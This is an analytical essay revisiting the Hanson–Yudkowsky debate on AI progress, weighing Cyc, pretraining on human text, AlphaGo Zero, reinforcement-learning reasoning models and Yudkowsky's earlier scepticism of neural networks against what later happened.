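In the WIRED interview *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat said that in about 1983 he noticed almost every branch of AI running into the same problem, which was that programs had no common sense. He started Cyc in 1984, and his staff wrote down facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that people have to be awake to eat, that you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

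*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes Cyc's method as a very classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in principle. Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as a statement in formal logic, and a separate inference engine combines statements to reach new ones. For example, suppose someone tells the system that Ana was eating at noon. It has a rule that people who are eating are awake, so it concludes that Ana was awake. It has another rule that people who are awake aren't dreaming, so it concludes that she wasn't dreaming. Nobody had to enter that last fact, and the system can show every step that led to it.

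Ten thousand groups of living things form about a hundred million pairs, so writing a statement like "no mouse is a moose" for each pair would be impractical. One general rule can replace almost all of these statements by having Cyc treat two groups as having no members in common unless one is already known to contain the other.

Lenat expected that once people had typed in enough knowledge for Cyc to understand ordinary text, it would learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that the project's central assumption, if it had one, was that content was the bottleneck in AI. They changed the program's design only when some piece of knowledge wouldn't fit into it.

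### Hanson's defence and the renaming test

Hanson defended Cyc in a December 2008 post called "I Heart Cyc". He found Lenat's theory plausible and thought AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch. He accepted that people could fairly criticise many of Cyc's choices, including using a logical format, focusing on answering questions and keeping most of the work private. But he thought any large project would attract such complaints, and that no other source came close to Cyc in size, scope and integration. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they had to translate it into another format.

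He didn't expect Cyc to become an AGI soon. It seemed to hold only a small fraction of human common sense, and this made him pessimistic about reaching human-level AI in the near future.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. He accepted that Cyc might really understand the word "four", but thought the rest of its knowledge was fake.

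A program might store the fact that otters eat fish as *eats(Otter, Fish)*, along with the statement *animal(Fish)* and a rule that whatever eats an animal is a predator. It can then conclude *predator(Otter)*. If the names are replaced with arbitrary symbols, the same lines read *G1(G2, G3)* and *G4(G3)*, and the rule becomes "if *G1(x, y)* and *G4(y)*, then *G5(x)*". The program still concludes *G5(G2)* by the same logic, but nothing in these lines connects *G2* with otters. They would fit just as well if *G1* meant "prints", *G2* publishers, *G3* novels, *G4* "is a kind of book" and *G5* "belongs to the book trade". In Yudkowsky's view, even with the original names, it was the reader who supplied the connection to otters.

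Hanson objected that conversation is a form of action. If someone replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a random symbol, that person could no longer converse, so people who clearly know things would also fail Yudkowsky's test. This is a good objection to the test as Yudkowsky stated it, but it doesn't help Cyc much, because a person with scrambled words could still cook dinner, while Cyc did little except answer questions. Hanson granted that being able to act in other ways adds a great deal to a mind's knowledge.

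Yudkowsky then pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't learn. He thought researchers should start with whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones. He suggested this might be answering encyclopedia questions, but said nobody knew. Today this looks like one of his better guesses, because language models began with text and acquired much of their skill at programming and planning from it, long before robots could match a chimpanzee's dexterity.

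### What happened to Cyc

By 2001 Cyc had taken an estimated 500 person-years of work and $50 million from backers including the US Defense Department and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. Liu finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Lenat repeatedly predicting a breakthrough that never came.

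Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid used it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to explain why it had selected each patient. But people first had to add new medical knowledge to the database, much as Lenat had to do for each new subject in Eurisko.

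In the 2011 live debate, Yudkowsky said that Cyc's failure to take off was evidence against Lenat's theory. Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough, and later wrote that Cyc might still have too little, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory wasn't quite unfalsifiable, but said it had become "incrementally more and more falsified". That description was fair in 2011 and has held up since. Lenat himself had expected Cyc to start learning on its own much earlier, though a defender can always say that it needed another 30 million rules.

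Hanson's own prediction is the clearest test. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the leading language models managed without it. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Gary Marcus (2023) proposed combining Cyc with language models, because Cyc can show its reasoning and language models often make things up. That may still be useful, but Cyc would then be checking an AI that gets most of its knowledge elsewhere.

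### Knowledge from human text

Cyc's failure discredits its way of entering knowledge but doesn't settle whether AI needed that knowledge. A few days after "I Heart Cyc", Hanson argued that building good rules of inference into an AI was worth doing but wouldn't get it very far unless its makers also found a way for it to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". But in the same post he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right "math-inspired architecture". He thought no cell, ecosystem or developed economy could be built that way either, because each needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure.

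Yudkowsky had said that nobody could get knowledge into a computer by giving it English statements, even after turning the words into tokens and arranging them in trees. But in 2011 he expected an AI with the right design to take a great deal of content off the Internet very quickly, because it could understand what it found there. When Hanson asked where a new mind would get its vast mental capacity, Yudkowsky answered in part that it could "cheat" and download the knowledge.

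Developers now do something close to this in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports using about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages. That is 1.2 million tokens for every rule in Cyc. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion. Some of this text comes from other models, which rewrite documents or generate practice problems, but those models also learned mostly from human writing.

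This is strong evidence for Hanson's claim about inheritance. Before training, a transformer with random parameters can't do anything useful, and almost everything it learns in pretraining comes from what people wrote down. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words before adulthood, around a hundred-thousandth of Qwen3's total. If Yudkowsky's good design was supposed to make learning efficient, the designs that succeeded don't have that property, and they make up for it by training on far more text.

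The "pure fantasy" remark has held up much worse. Someone who fully believed it in 2008 would have been astonished by a simple, mathematically defined network that learns to translate, write programs and pass law exams from a large body of text. One point in Hanson's defence is that the prediction hasn't formally failed, because people still dispute whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. But the method has achieved so much that "fantasy" is clearly the wrong word for it.

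His better defence is that text isn't raw data, because people have already decided what was worth noticing, named it and explained how it fits together. A network that learns from text inherits their work. Hanson made a similar point in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked whether a baby learns from raw data. He answered that babies do get raw data, but that genes also guide which patterns they look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them a lot of things. Developers also process the text further by removing duplicates and rubbish, and by choosing how much computer code or mathematics to include. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model (2023) credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with work on the architecture.

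On this reading, Hanson's two statements are consistent, and the network's success even supports him. But he made the remark while defending the idea behind Cyc, in reply to people who hoped to avoid the slow work of assembling knowledge in a shared format. Pretraining avoids most of that work, because nobody has to specify what a fact is or which facts go together. So Hanson was right about where the knowledge would come from, but he overestimated how much of it people would have to organise by hand.

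Yudkowsky's prediction about the Internet turned out well, except for a large difference in the order of events. He imagined an AI that would understand before it started reading, whereas a language model acquires whatever understanding it has by reading. His reasons for dismissing Cyc therefore need some revision.

Language models receive each token as an arbitrary number. If someone shuffled these numbers consistently throughout the training text before training began, the network would learn just as well, because it can learn what a number stands for only from how the numbers occur together. In a sense, then, it learns entirely from arbitrary symbols. If someone shuffled the numbers after training, the network would produce nonsense, as Hanson's scrambled speaker would.

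This suggests that arbitrary symbols can carry knowledge if there are enough of them in enough different combinations. Three statements about *G2* could be about otters or publishers, but a billion sentences leave much less doubt about what the symbols mean. Cyc was probably too small and too uniform for this, and it had no good way of learning from what it held. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc wouldn't work, but his general principle, that nobody can get knowledge into a machine through words turned into tokens, was too strong.

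### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and had just one neural network, which estimated the best moves and the likely winner from the board position.

At each turn the program looked ahead, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions they led to. This search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves found by the search and the result of the game. Each improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, the program played better than any human.

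Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children, yet the program improved when DeepMind discarded all of it. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated human knowledge was supposed to keep an AI from racing ahead, but here that knowledge had been worse than useless. He also thought Hanson's view implied that a single laboratory shouldn't be able to pull so far ahead, since it would need specialised parts from many other companies, whereas AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.

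Yudkowsky also stressed how fast computer Go had improved. In about two years, it had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted he would have lost money betting against progress this fast. He knew that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But if Hanson now wanted to argue that the real world is different because it contains facts that are very hard to learn, Yudkowsky asked him to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

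Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, yet nobody had come near AGI by collecting them. He thought AlphaGo Zero deserved praise as a new tool of this kind, but that one more couldn't be much evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, but thought the mass of detail mattered more in most useful software, which combines tools in complicated ways.

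This was a reasonable reply to the claim about architecture, but it didn't fully answer the claim about human knowledge. People had built up deep knowledge of Go over generations, and that knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. The result should have shifted Hanson's view at least a little. How far depends on how many real tasks resemble Go in having exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice.

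The three days also understate how much the program needed. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports 4.9 million practice games in that time, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would need about twelve years to play them all, so around 1,500 machines must have played at once. The four specialised Google chips that Yudkowsky mentioned were the hardware AlphaGo Zero used to play a match. DeepMind had replaced human experience with an enormous amount of machine experience, which in Go requires only computing time.

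Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the argument also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple standard transformer with a lot of compute had beaten more specialised programs. The comparison holds for simplicity but not for human knowledge, because GPT-3 learned from text written by people, while AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games.

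### Other systems with and without human data

The evidence from later game programs is mixed. The 2023 count of the debate's predictions lists, as slight evidence for Hanson, the claim that neither DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II nor OpenAI's for the team game Dota 2 could train without starting from human data. The claim is correct for DeepMind's program, but OpenAI's could train without that data.

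| Program | Game | Human games in training | Other human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Yes, at the start | Hand-made descriptions of the board |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | None | The rules of the game |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Yes, at the start and as a guide later | Some limits on how it acts |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | None | Hand-designed rewards, some scripted decisions |

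*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI Five started from random parameters and learned by playing against copies of itself until it beat the world champions. It learned by reinforcement, meaning that training made actions more likely if they led to a higher score. Dota 2 has hidden information, long games and many possible actions, so it was a harder test than Go of learning without human examples.

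But people still built their knowledge of Dota into the program in other ways. People who knew the game designed a score that rewarded useful steps, such as collecting gold, long before a match was decided. The program relied on hand-written scripts to choose which items to buy, and it handled only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters. So the example favours Yudkowsky on recorded human play, but gives Hanson some support on human knowledge more broadly.

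Researchers have since tried similar methods on language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained one model, R1-Zero, to reason without showing it any human-written examples of reasoning. The model tried mathematics and programming problems, and a program checked its answers and rewarded the correct ones. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, though nobody had explicitly taught it to.

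Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems too. Their model invented small programming tasks and then tried to solve them, and a computer ran the code to check its answers. The model improved at programming and mathematics, and matched or outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, neither model started from nothing, although the results look similar and cover a much broader field. DeepSeek began with a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Zhao and colleagues also began with pretrained models. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions in which somebody makes a mistake, notices it and starts again, so the later training may mostly have made these habits more frequent.

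Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when given a hundred or more. This suggests that the training mainly made models more reliable at finding solutions the original models could already find. Longer training on more varied tasks might do more. For now, the best support for Yudkowsky's view of human knowledge comes from games, while reinforcement learning on language models builds on inherited knowledge of the kind Hanson described.

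### Where content ends and architecture begins

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. In the live debate, Hanson accepted that filling a head with a lot more "stuff" could make it vastly more powerful. He said he would call most of this stuff content, while Yudkowsky might call it architecture, but that architecture made of a million little pieces was more or less content. He wanted to know whether just one or two things could make such a difference.

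By that standard, a trained language model is mostly content. Its abilities are spread over billions of parameters, and nobody can point to one or two that make it intelligent. But Yudkowsky argued that Hanson would be right only if a mind needed content and there was also no master trick for learning or producing it. Predicting the next token and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error looks very much like a master trick. The same short procedure lets a model learn French grammar, organic chemistry and the rules of chess without developers having to write a new method for each.

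The count therefore favours Hanson if it covers the pieces in the finished system, and Yudkowsky if it covers only the methods that put them there. Some abilities don't fit either label well. A large language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper on GPT-3, reported this as its main finding. No programmer wrote this ability, which appeared in training along with the facts. Yet an ability to learn sounds like architecture, and even Hanson's definition would probably include it.

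The wording matters less for the original question of whether a small team's AI could overtake everyone else. Hanson said that a machine in a basement would stay far behind the world unless it could inherit what people already knew. It can now inherit a great deal, because much of human knowledge is on the Internet and there is a general method for absorbing it. The need for accumulated knowledge has therefore held newcomers back less than he thought, at least where people have written that knowledge down. The cost of absorbing it has held them back more, since the results of training improve predictably with the amount of compute and text, and a small team in a basement has little compute.

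Knowledge that isn't in human text may still protect the world as Hanson expected. This includes a company's unwritten habits, a surgeon's sense of touch and the results of experiments nobody has run. If AIs can acquire this knowledge quickly through their own practice, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, human records were a convenient starting point and Yudkowsky was right about their long-run importance. A fair test would be a system that reached broad competence without any human text, but nobody has built one yet.

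## The dismissal of neural networks

The systems that learned from all this text are neural networks, which Yudkowsky had been arguing against since 1998, when he was nineteen. He criticized symbolic AI just as harshly. In that older approach, programs follow written rules to manipulate explicit symbols. Critics now treat his remarks about networks as one of his clearest mistakes. His defenders say he was attacking bad arguments for networks, not networks themselves.

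### What Yudkowsky wrote

In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to someone on a mailing list who thought artificial networks were promising. This person argued that the networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that one could easily predict memory, analogy, imagination and intuition emerging from them. Yudkowsky called both classical AI and connectionism (the usual name for the neural network approach) "flat wrong". He argued that thought would not appear by magic in either kind of system, and that people would have to program it by hand, with a lot of hard work.

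His example was analogy, for which he recommended Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's research group that solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Its programmers had broken analogy down into bonds between letters, groups of letters and ways of describing them. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues gave such puzzles to GPT-3, which nobody had programmed to make analogies, and it matched or beat students on most of them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT models did much worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, while people still did well. The models' ability was less robust than people's, but the stranger on the mailing list had still made the better forecast.

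Another part of the 1998 post has aged well. Yudkowsky wanted a high-level mind that would direct fast, stupid algorithms the way a person uses a pocket calculator. Language models now do this when they write a short program to do arithmetic, though the part directing the algorithms is a neural network. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, so his posts from 2007 and 2008 should count for more.

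In a 2007 post, he used neural networks as his standard example of an idea that people call original only because they have heard others call it that. He complained that everyone outside the field thought of networks as the revolutionary replacement for logical AI. They had held that reputation for three decades without producing general intelligence.

He went into more detail in November 2008, beginning with the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. When it gets a training example wrong, the training procedure moves the weights a little in the right direction. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a perceptron can't learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

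In the proof, each input is 0 or 1, the weights are *w₁* and *w₂*, and the threshold is *t*. The output must be "no" when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must be "yes" when either input is on alone, so *w₁* and *w₂* must each be greater than *t*. But then *w₁* + *w₂* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron outputs "yes" when both inputs are on, when it should output "no".

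An extra layer solves the problem. One of its units detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. The units in the extra layer must apply a threshold or some other nonlinear function, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer. For years nobody knew how to train such a network. Backpropagation, the step in modern training that calculates which way to move each parameter, solved this. It uses calculus to find how a small change in each unit of the last layer would affect the error, then repeats this for each earlier layer, back to the inputs.

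Yudkowsky admired backpropagation, which he thought contained much deeper mathematics than symbolic reasoning did ("Newton versus Aristotle"), and he granted that it worked well on many real problems. It seemed so obvious to him in hindsight that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed that researchers got to it from the perceptron in a couple of hours. By his dates, they took seventeen years. He cited the delay as a warning to people who thought there was no hurry to start on the theory of Friendly AI.

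Yudkowsky objected to how neural networks were marketed. Connectionists argued that logical systems had failed, that intelligence therefore wasn't logical, and that neural networks were the answer. He pointed out that this makes sense only if there are two options, and that the failure of one technique is very little evidence about any other. He gave examples that fitted neither camp, including Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, and a running robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation taken from biology.

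Yudkowsky's last example was Google's translation program. Someone at a conference had called it a triumph for the bottom-up camp because nobody on the team that built the Arabic translator spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky replied that the program used well-understood statistical methods, and that the team's not speaking Arabic was no stranger than Deep Blue's programmers being poor at chess.

One reader of the post objected that the division was real, at least culturally. AI researchers in the 1980s had not learned continuous mathematics and didn't want it in their papers. For many people, neural networks stood for a wider move from logical rules to adjustable numbers. This reader saw something important that Yudkowsky had missed. Google moved its translator to neural networks in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer translation errors than with the old system.

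The same post was at least as negative about symbolic AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the systems usually called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI") would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon. He based this claim on his own theory of intelligence and said that it didn't follow from the long record of failed systems.

A comment Yudkowsky made a few weeks later shows most clearly what he did expect to work. Hanson (2008) had argued in *Shared AI Wins* that AI needed a lot of content, and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would learn much of what it needed. But he thought its makers had to build Bayes' rule, causal graphs and modus ponens (the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q") into the first version, as part of how the program worked rather than as facts for it to look up. Transformers have none of these built in, and acquire whatever rough ability they have in these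 kinds of reasoning through training.

The day after Hanson's post, Yudkowsky published *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which opens with a conversation he recalled. A man asks whether Yudkowsky is using neural networks, and he answers "emphatically not". The man says neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that people's ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work, and that not knowing how your own AI works is bad.

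Yudkowsky listed five proposals for AGI in this essay. He conceded that brain scanning and simulated evolution would eventually succeed, but made no such concession about running neural networks on a supercomputer. That proposal is the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

He compared people who tried to build AI without understanding intelligence to alchemists, who memorised what different acids do and never thought of looking for atoms. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can only master them by learning those details.

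### People who expected networks to work

Some well-known forecasters had been more hopeful, including I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky credited with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965, Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it would need a huge number of parts working at the same time, which might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. His guess about the design was much better than his prediction that such a machine would probably exist before 2000.

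Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, made a similar argument in 1998 in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" He thought that with fast enough hardware, people could get the software by imitating how the brain learns. They would need plenty of sensory input, as well as the right learning rules and a suitable starting structure, both of which he expected neuroscience to supply. He was right that learning would replace most of the programming, but neuroscience has contributed very little to the transformer.

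The people who built networks had more specific reasons. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a January 2026 interview in which the French computer scientist Yann LeCun describes reading a book in the 1980s, as a student, about a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget. Chomsky, a linguist, thought humans have an inbuilt capacity for language, while Piaget, a psychologist, thought they learn most of it. LeCun decided that Chomsky could not possibly be right and that intelligence is about learning. In 1998, when Yudkowsky was writing that people had to program thought by hand, LeCun and his colleagues reported that their neural network system was reading several million bank cheques a day. Their best-known network for recognising digits had only about 60,000 parameters.

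Networks with many layers were still hard to train. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues reported that they had trained one by first training each layer in turn on unlabeled images and then adjusting the whole network. Their network got 1.25% wrong on a standard test of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for the best rival general-purpose method and about 1.5% for ordinary backpropagation. The improvement was small, but it persuaded some researchers that deep networks were worth another try.

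In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov built a network that compressed a 784-pixel image to 30 numbers through smaller and smaller layers, then reconstructed the image from those numbers. They wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that such networks would work if computers were fast enough, datasets large enough and the starting weights good enough. They thought all three conditions now held.

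Yoshua Bengio and LeCun made the general case for many layers in 2007. Some problems need an enormous number of units in a shallow system but only a few in a deep one. One example is parity, which asks whether an odd number of inputs are on. XOR is parity for two inputs, so a deep system can handle 30 inputs by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, using 29 XOR operations in five levels. A shallow system that lists every combination with an odd number of inputs on needs 2²⁹ entries, or about 537 million. Bengio and LeCun thought most of the tasks that interest AI researchers were more like parity than like the problems shallow methods handled well.

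By November 2008 there were serious arguments that larger and deeper networks would do much better, but neural networks hadn't yet done anything that would impress an outsider. Even someone who found it obvious that networks must work, because brains are networks, could point to little beyond recognizing digits. People who followed the subject at the time remember that AGI from neural networks seemed extremely far away. An often-mentioned exception is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He based his forecast partly on the growth of computing power, which turned out to be a good basis, and partly on recent discoveries about the brain, which the leading systems of the 2020s hardly use.

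### The ImageNet result of 2012

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Swiss group reduced the error rate on handwritten digits to 0.35%. They used an existing learning algorithm, backpropagation, with more units and layers, many distorted copies of the training images, and a graphics card to speed up the arithmetic.

Recognizing digits was still a much easier problem than classifying the photographs in ImageNet. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered about 15 million of these from the Internet and paid online workers to label them in 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual competition used part of the collection, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses for each test image, and the top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

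Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet competition in 2012. Their network had about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's digit reader. Five of its eight layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a pattern learned in one corner could be recognised in another. The other three connected every unit to every unit in the layer before. The network was too big for a single graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each. Training took five to six days.

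| System | Competition data | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2010 | 2010 | 28.2% |
| Best published result before the Toronto network | 2010 | 25.7% |
| One Toronto network | 2010 | 17.0% |
| Runner-up in 2012 | 2012 | 26.2% |
| Average of five Toronto networks | 2012 | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two with extra training images | 2012 | 15.3% |

The winning entry made about 42% fewer errors than the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. By 2015 the best network had an error rate of 3.6%.

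Most of the method was old, including backpropagation and convolutional layers, which were both familiar by the end of the 1980s. One newer part was a simple function for each unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a smaller experiment, this let a network reach the same training error six times faster than with the S-shaped function people had used before. Another was dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that they can't depend too much on each other. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton succeeded without the layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in neural networks in 2006.

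"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) reported that removing any of the network's middle layers raised the error rate of its first guess by about two percentage points, which suggested that depth mattered. The paper concluded that its results would improve simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Over the next decade, this forecast held up better than almost any made in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate.

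### The argument from the brain

Yudkowsky's most careful criticism concerned the claim that networks would become intelligent because they resemble brains. In 2008 he wrote that two things can share one property without sharing another. Earthworms also have networks of neurons, so the resemblance gives no reason to expect an artificial network to turn out like a human rather than an earthworm. He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that the brain's abilities might have nothing to do with being made of neurons and might come entirely from the long natural selection that shaped it.

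This is logically correct, and many brain-inspired networks never did anything useful. Biology contributed something to the ImageNet network, whose convolutional layers go back to a 1980 design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex of cats. Biology contributed almost nothing to the transformer, which matters more for AGI. Anyone who planned only to copy some feature of the brain and make it bigger would probably have failed.

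But the brain was still good evidence for neural networks, even if it didn't prove they would work. It showed that a large number of fairly simple units can produce general intelligence if experience adjusts the connections between them. It didn't show which learning rule would work on a computer, but no other approach had a working example. Yudkowsky's earthworm example doesn't help his case much either, because a human brain has vastly more neurons, and size turned out to matter a great deal for artificial networks too.

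Trained networks have also come to resemble brains in ways that nobody designed. The first layer of the 2012 network learned to detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from monkeys' brains and found that the networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how the neurons would respond.

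Yudkowsky's remark about natural selection may help explain why networks succeeded. Like natural selection, backpropagation shapes a system through a very large number of small improvements, without anyone understanding the result. Yet he expected only simulated evolution to work in the end. Evolution takes a lot of computation because it tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, whereas backpropagation computes a useful change to every weight at once. Yudkowsky had explained this difference in his November 2008 post, where he called random changes "the truly stupid way" to train a network. He had most of the premises of an argument for optimism about networks, but he didn't make that argument.

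### Was he attacking the method or the reasoning?

Readers still argue about whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks wouldn't lead to AGI or merely complained about people who said they would. His defenders can cite some good passages for the second reading. In the November 2008 post he noted that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but immediately added that he didn't think this supported any particular conclusion. He praised the mathematics of backpropagation and was delighted by the robot with twenty neurons. He wrote elsewhere that any ad hoc method that works will turn out to have Bayesian structure underneath, which allows for networks that work.

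In 2010, he said that most work calling itself AGI failed immediately. But he thought this was partly a selection effect, because a sensible academic who had solved a piece of the problem would call the work plain AI to protect his reputation. If so, ordinary machine learning may already have contained part of the answer.

The best evidence that Yudkowsky did not dismiss neural networks is in his 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, where he wrote that neural networks and simulated evolution had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". His nightmare was that people would have a catalogue of mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that could be combined into a dangerous AI but not a safe one. Someone who considered neural networks a dead end would have had less reason to worry about this.

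Under the November 2008 post, a commenter signing as Marvin Minsky complained that a network without loops couldn't even tell whether a picture contains one connected object or two, unless it had an enormous number of layers. Yudkowsky didn't find this surprising, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." In another post that year, he mocked people who build a big interconnected network and expect intelligence to emerge from it. He wrote that nothing happens when they do, and asked why it should.

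Yudkowsky came close to a testable prediction in a 2008 post about categories that sound simple but conceal most of the difficulty. He asked why one couldn't make a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, so that it could generate winning ones. He answered that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple and had been wrong. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried something similar, training a transformer with 270 million parameters on ten million games. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people without looking ahead. Its training data included a conventional chess program's scores for the possible moves in each position, which gave it more information than wins and losses alone. But the network still had to generalise from those scores to positions it had never seen, which was the step Yudkowsky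 thought people were treating as magic.

Overall, the evidence favours the critics. Yudkowsky never said that neural networks couldn't work, and some of the people he mocked deserved it. But a reader who trusted him in 2008 would have concluded that networks were unpromising, and would have been very surprised by the next fifteen years. He also left networks out when he named the routes that would eventually succeed, which is hard to explain unless he thought they were unlikely to work.

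Some defenders say that the networks of 2007 were inadequate and that the modern ones needed further ideas. This is true of the transformer but less true of the ImageNet network, which was mostly the method he had described in November 2008 with more units, data and computing power. The enthusiasts of 2007 were recommending a direction for research, which turned out to be a good one. They had not claimed that their existing networks were about to become AGI.

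Yudkowsky repeatedly made fun of neural networks in his posts, which doesn't fit another suggestion, that he saw their potential and kept quiet because he considered them dangerous. If he had wanted to avoid drawing attention to them, he could have left them out. He could also have written down his prediction, kept it secret, and published a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it would have let him prove later what he had written and claim credit. Nobody has produced one, so he can't get credit for a secret prediction.

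How many points Yudkowsky loses depends on the scoring rule. A strict rule penalises anyone who failed to foresee something important, which in 2008 included him and nearly everyone else. A more lenient rule penalises only wrong predictions, so he loses points only if his sarcasm counts as a prediction. If it does, his mistake was worse than silence, because most people who failed to foresee deep learning hadn't spent years discouraging others from taking neural networks seriously.

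### Yudkowsky's later statements

In an online conversation in 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't recall any in particular, and said that on his view of the world he wasn't supposed to know such things except in rare cases. This protects him from some criticism, but it means he can't claim much credit for anticipating the systems of those years.

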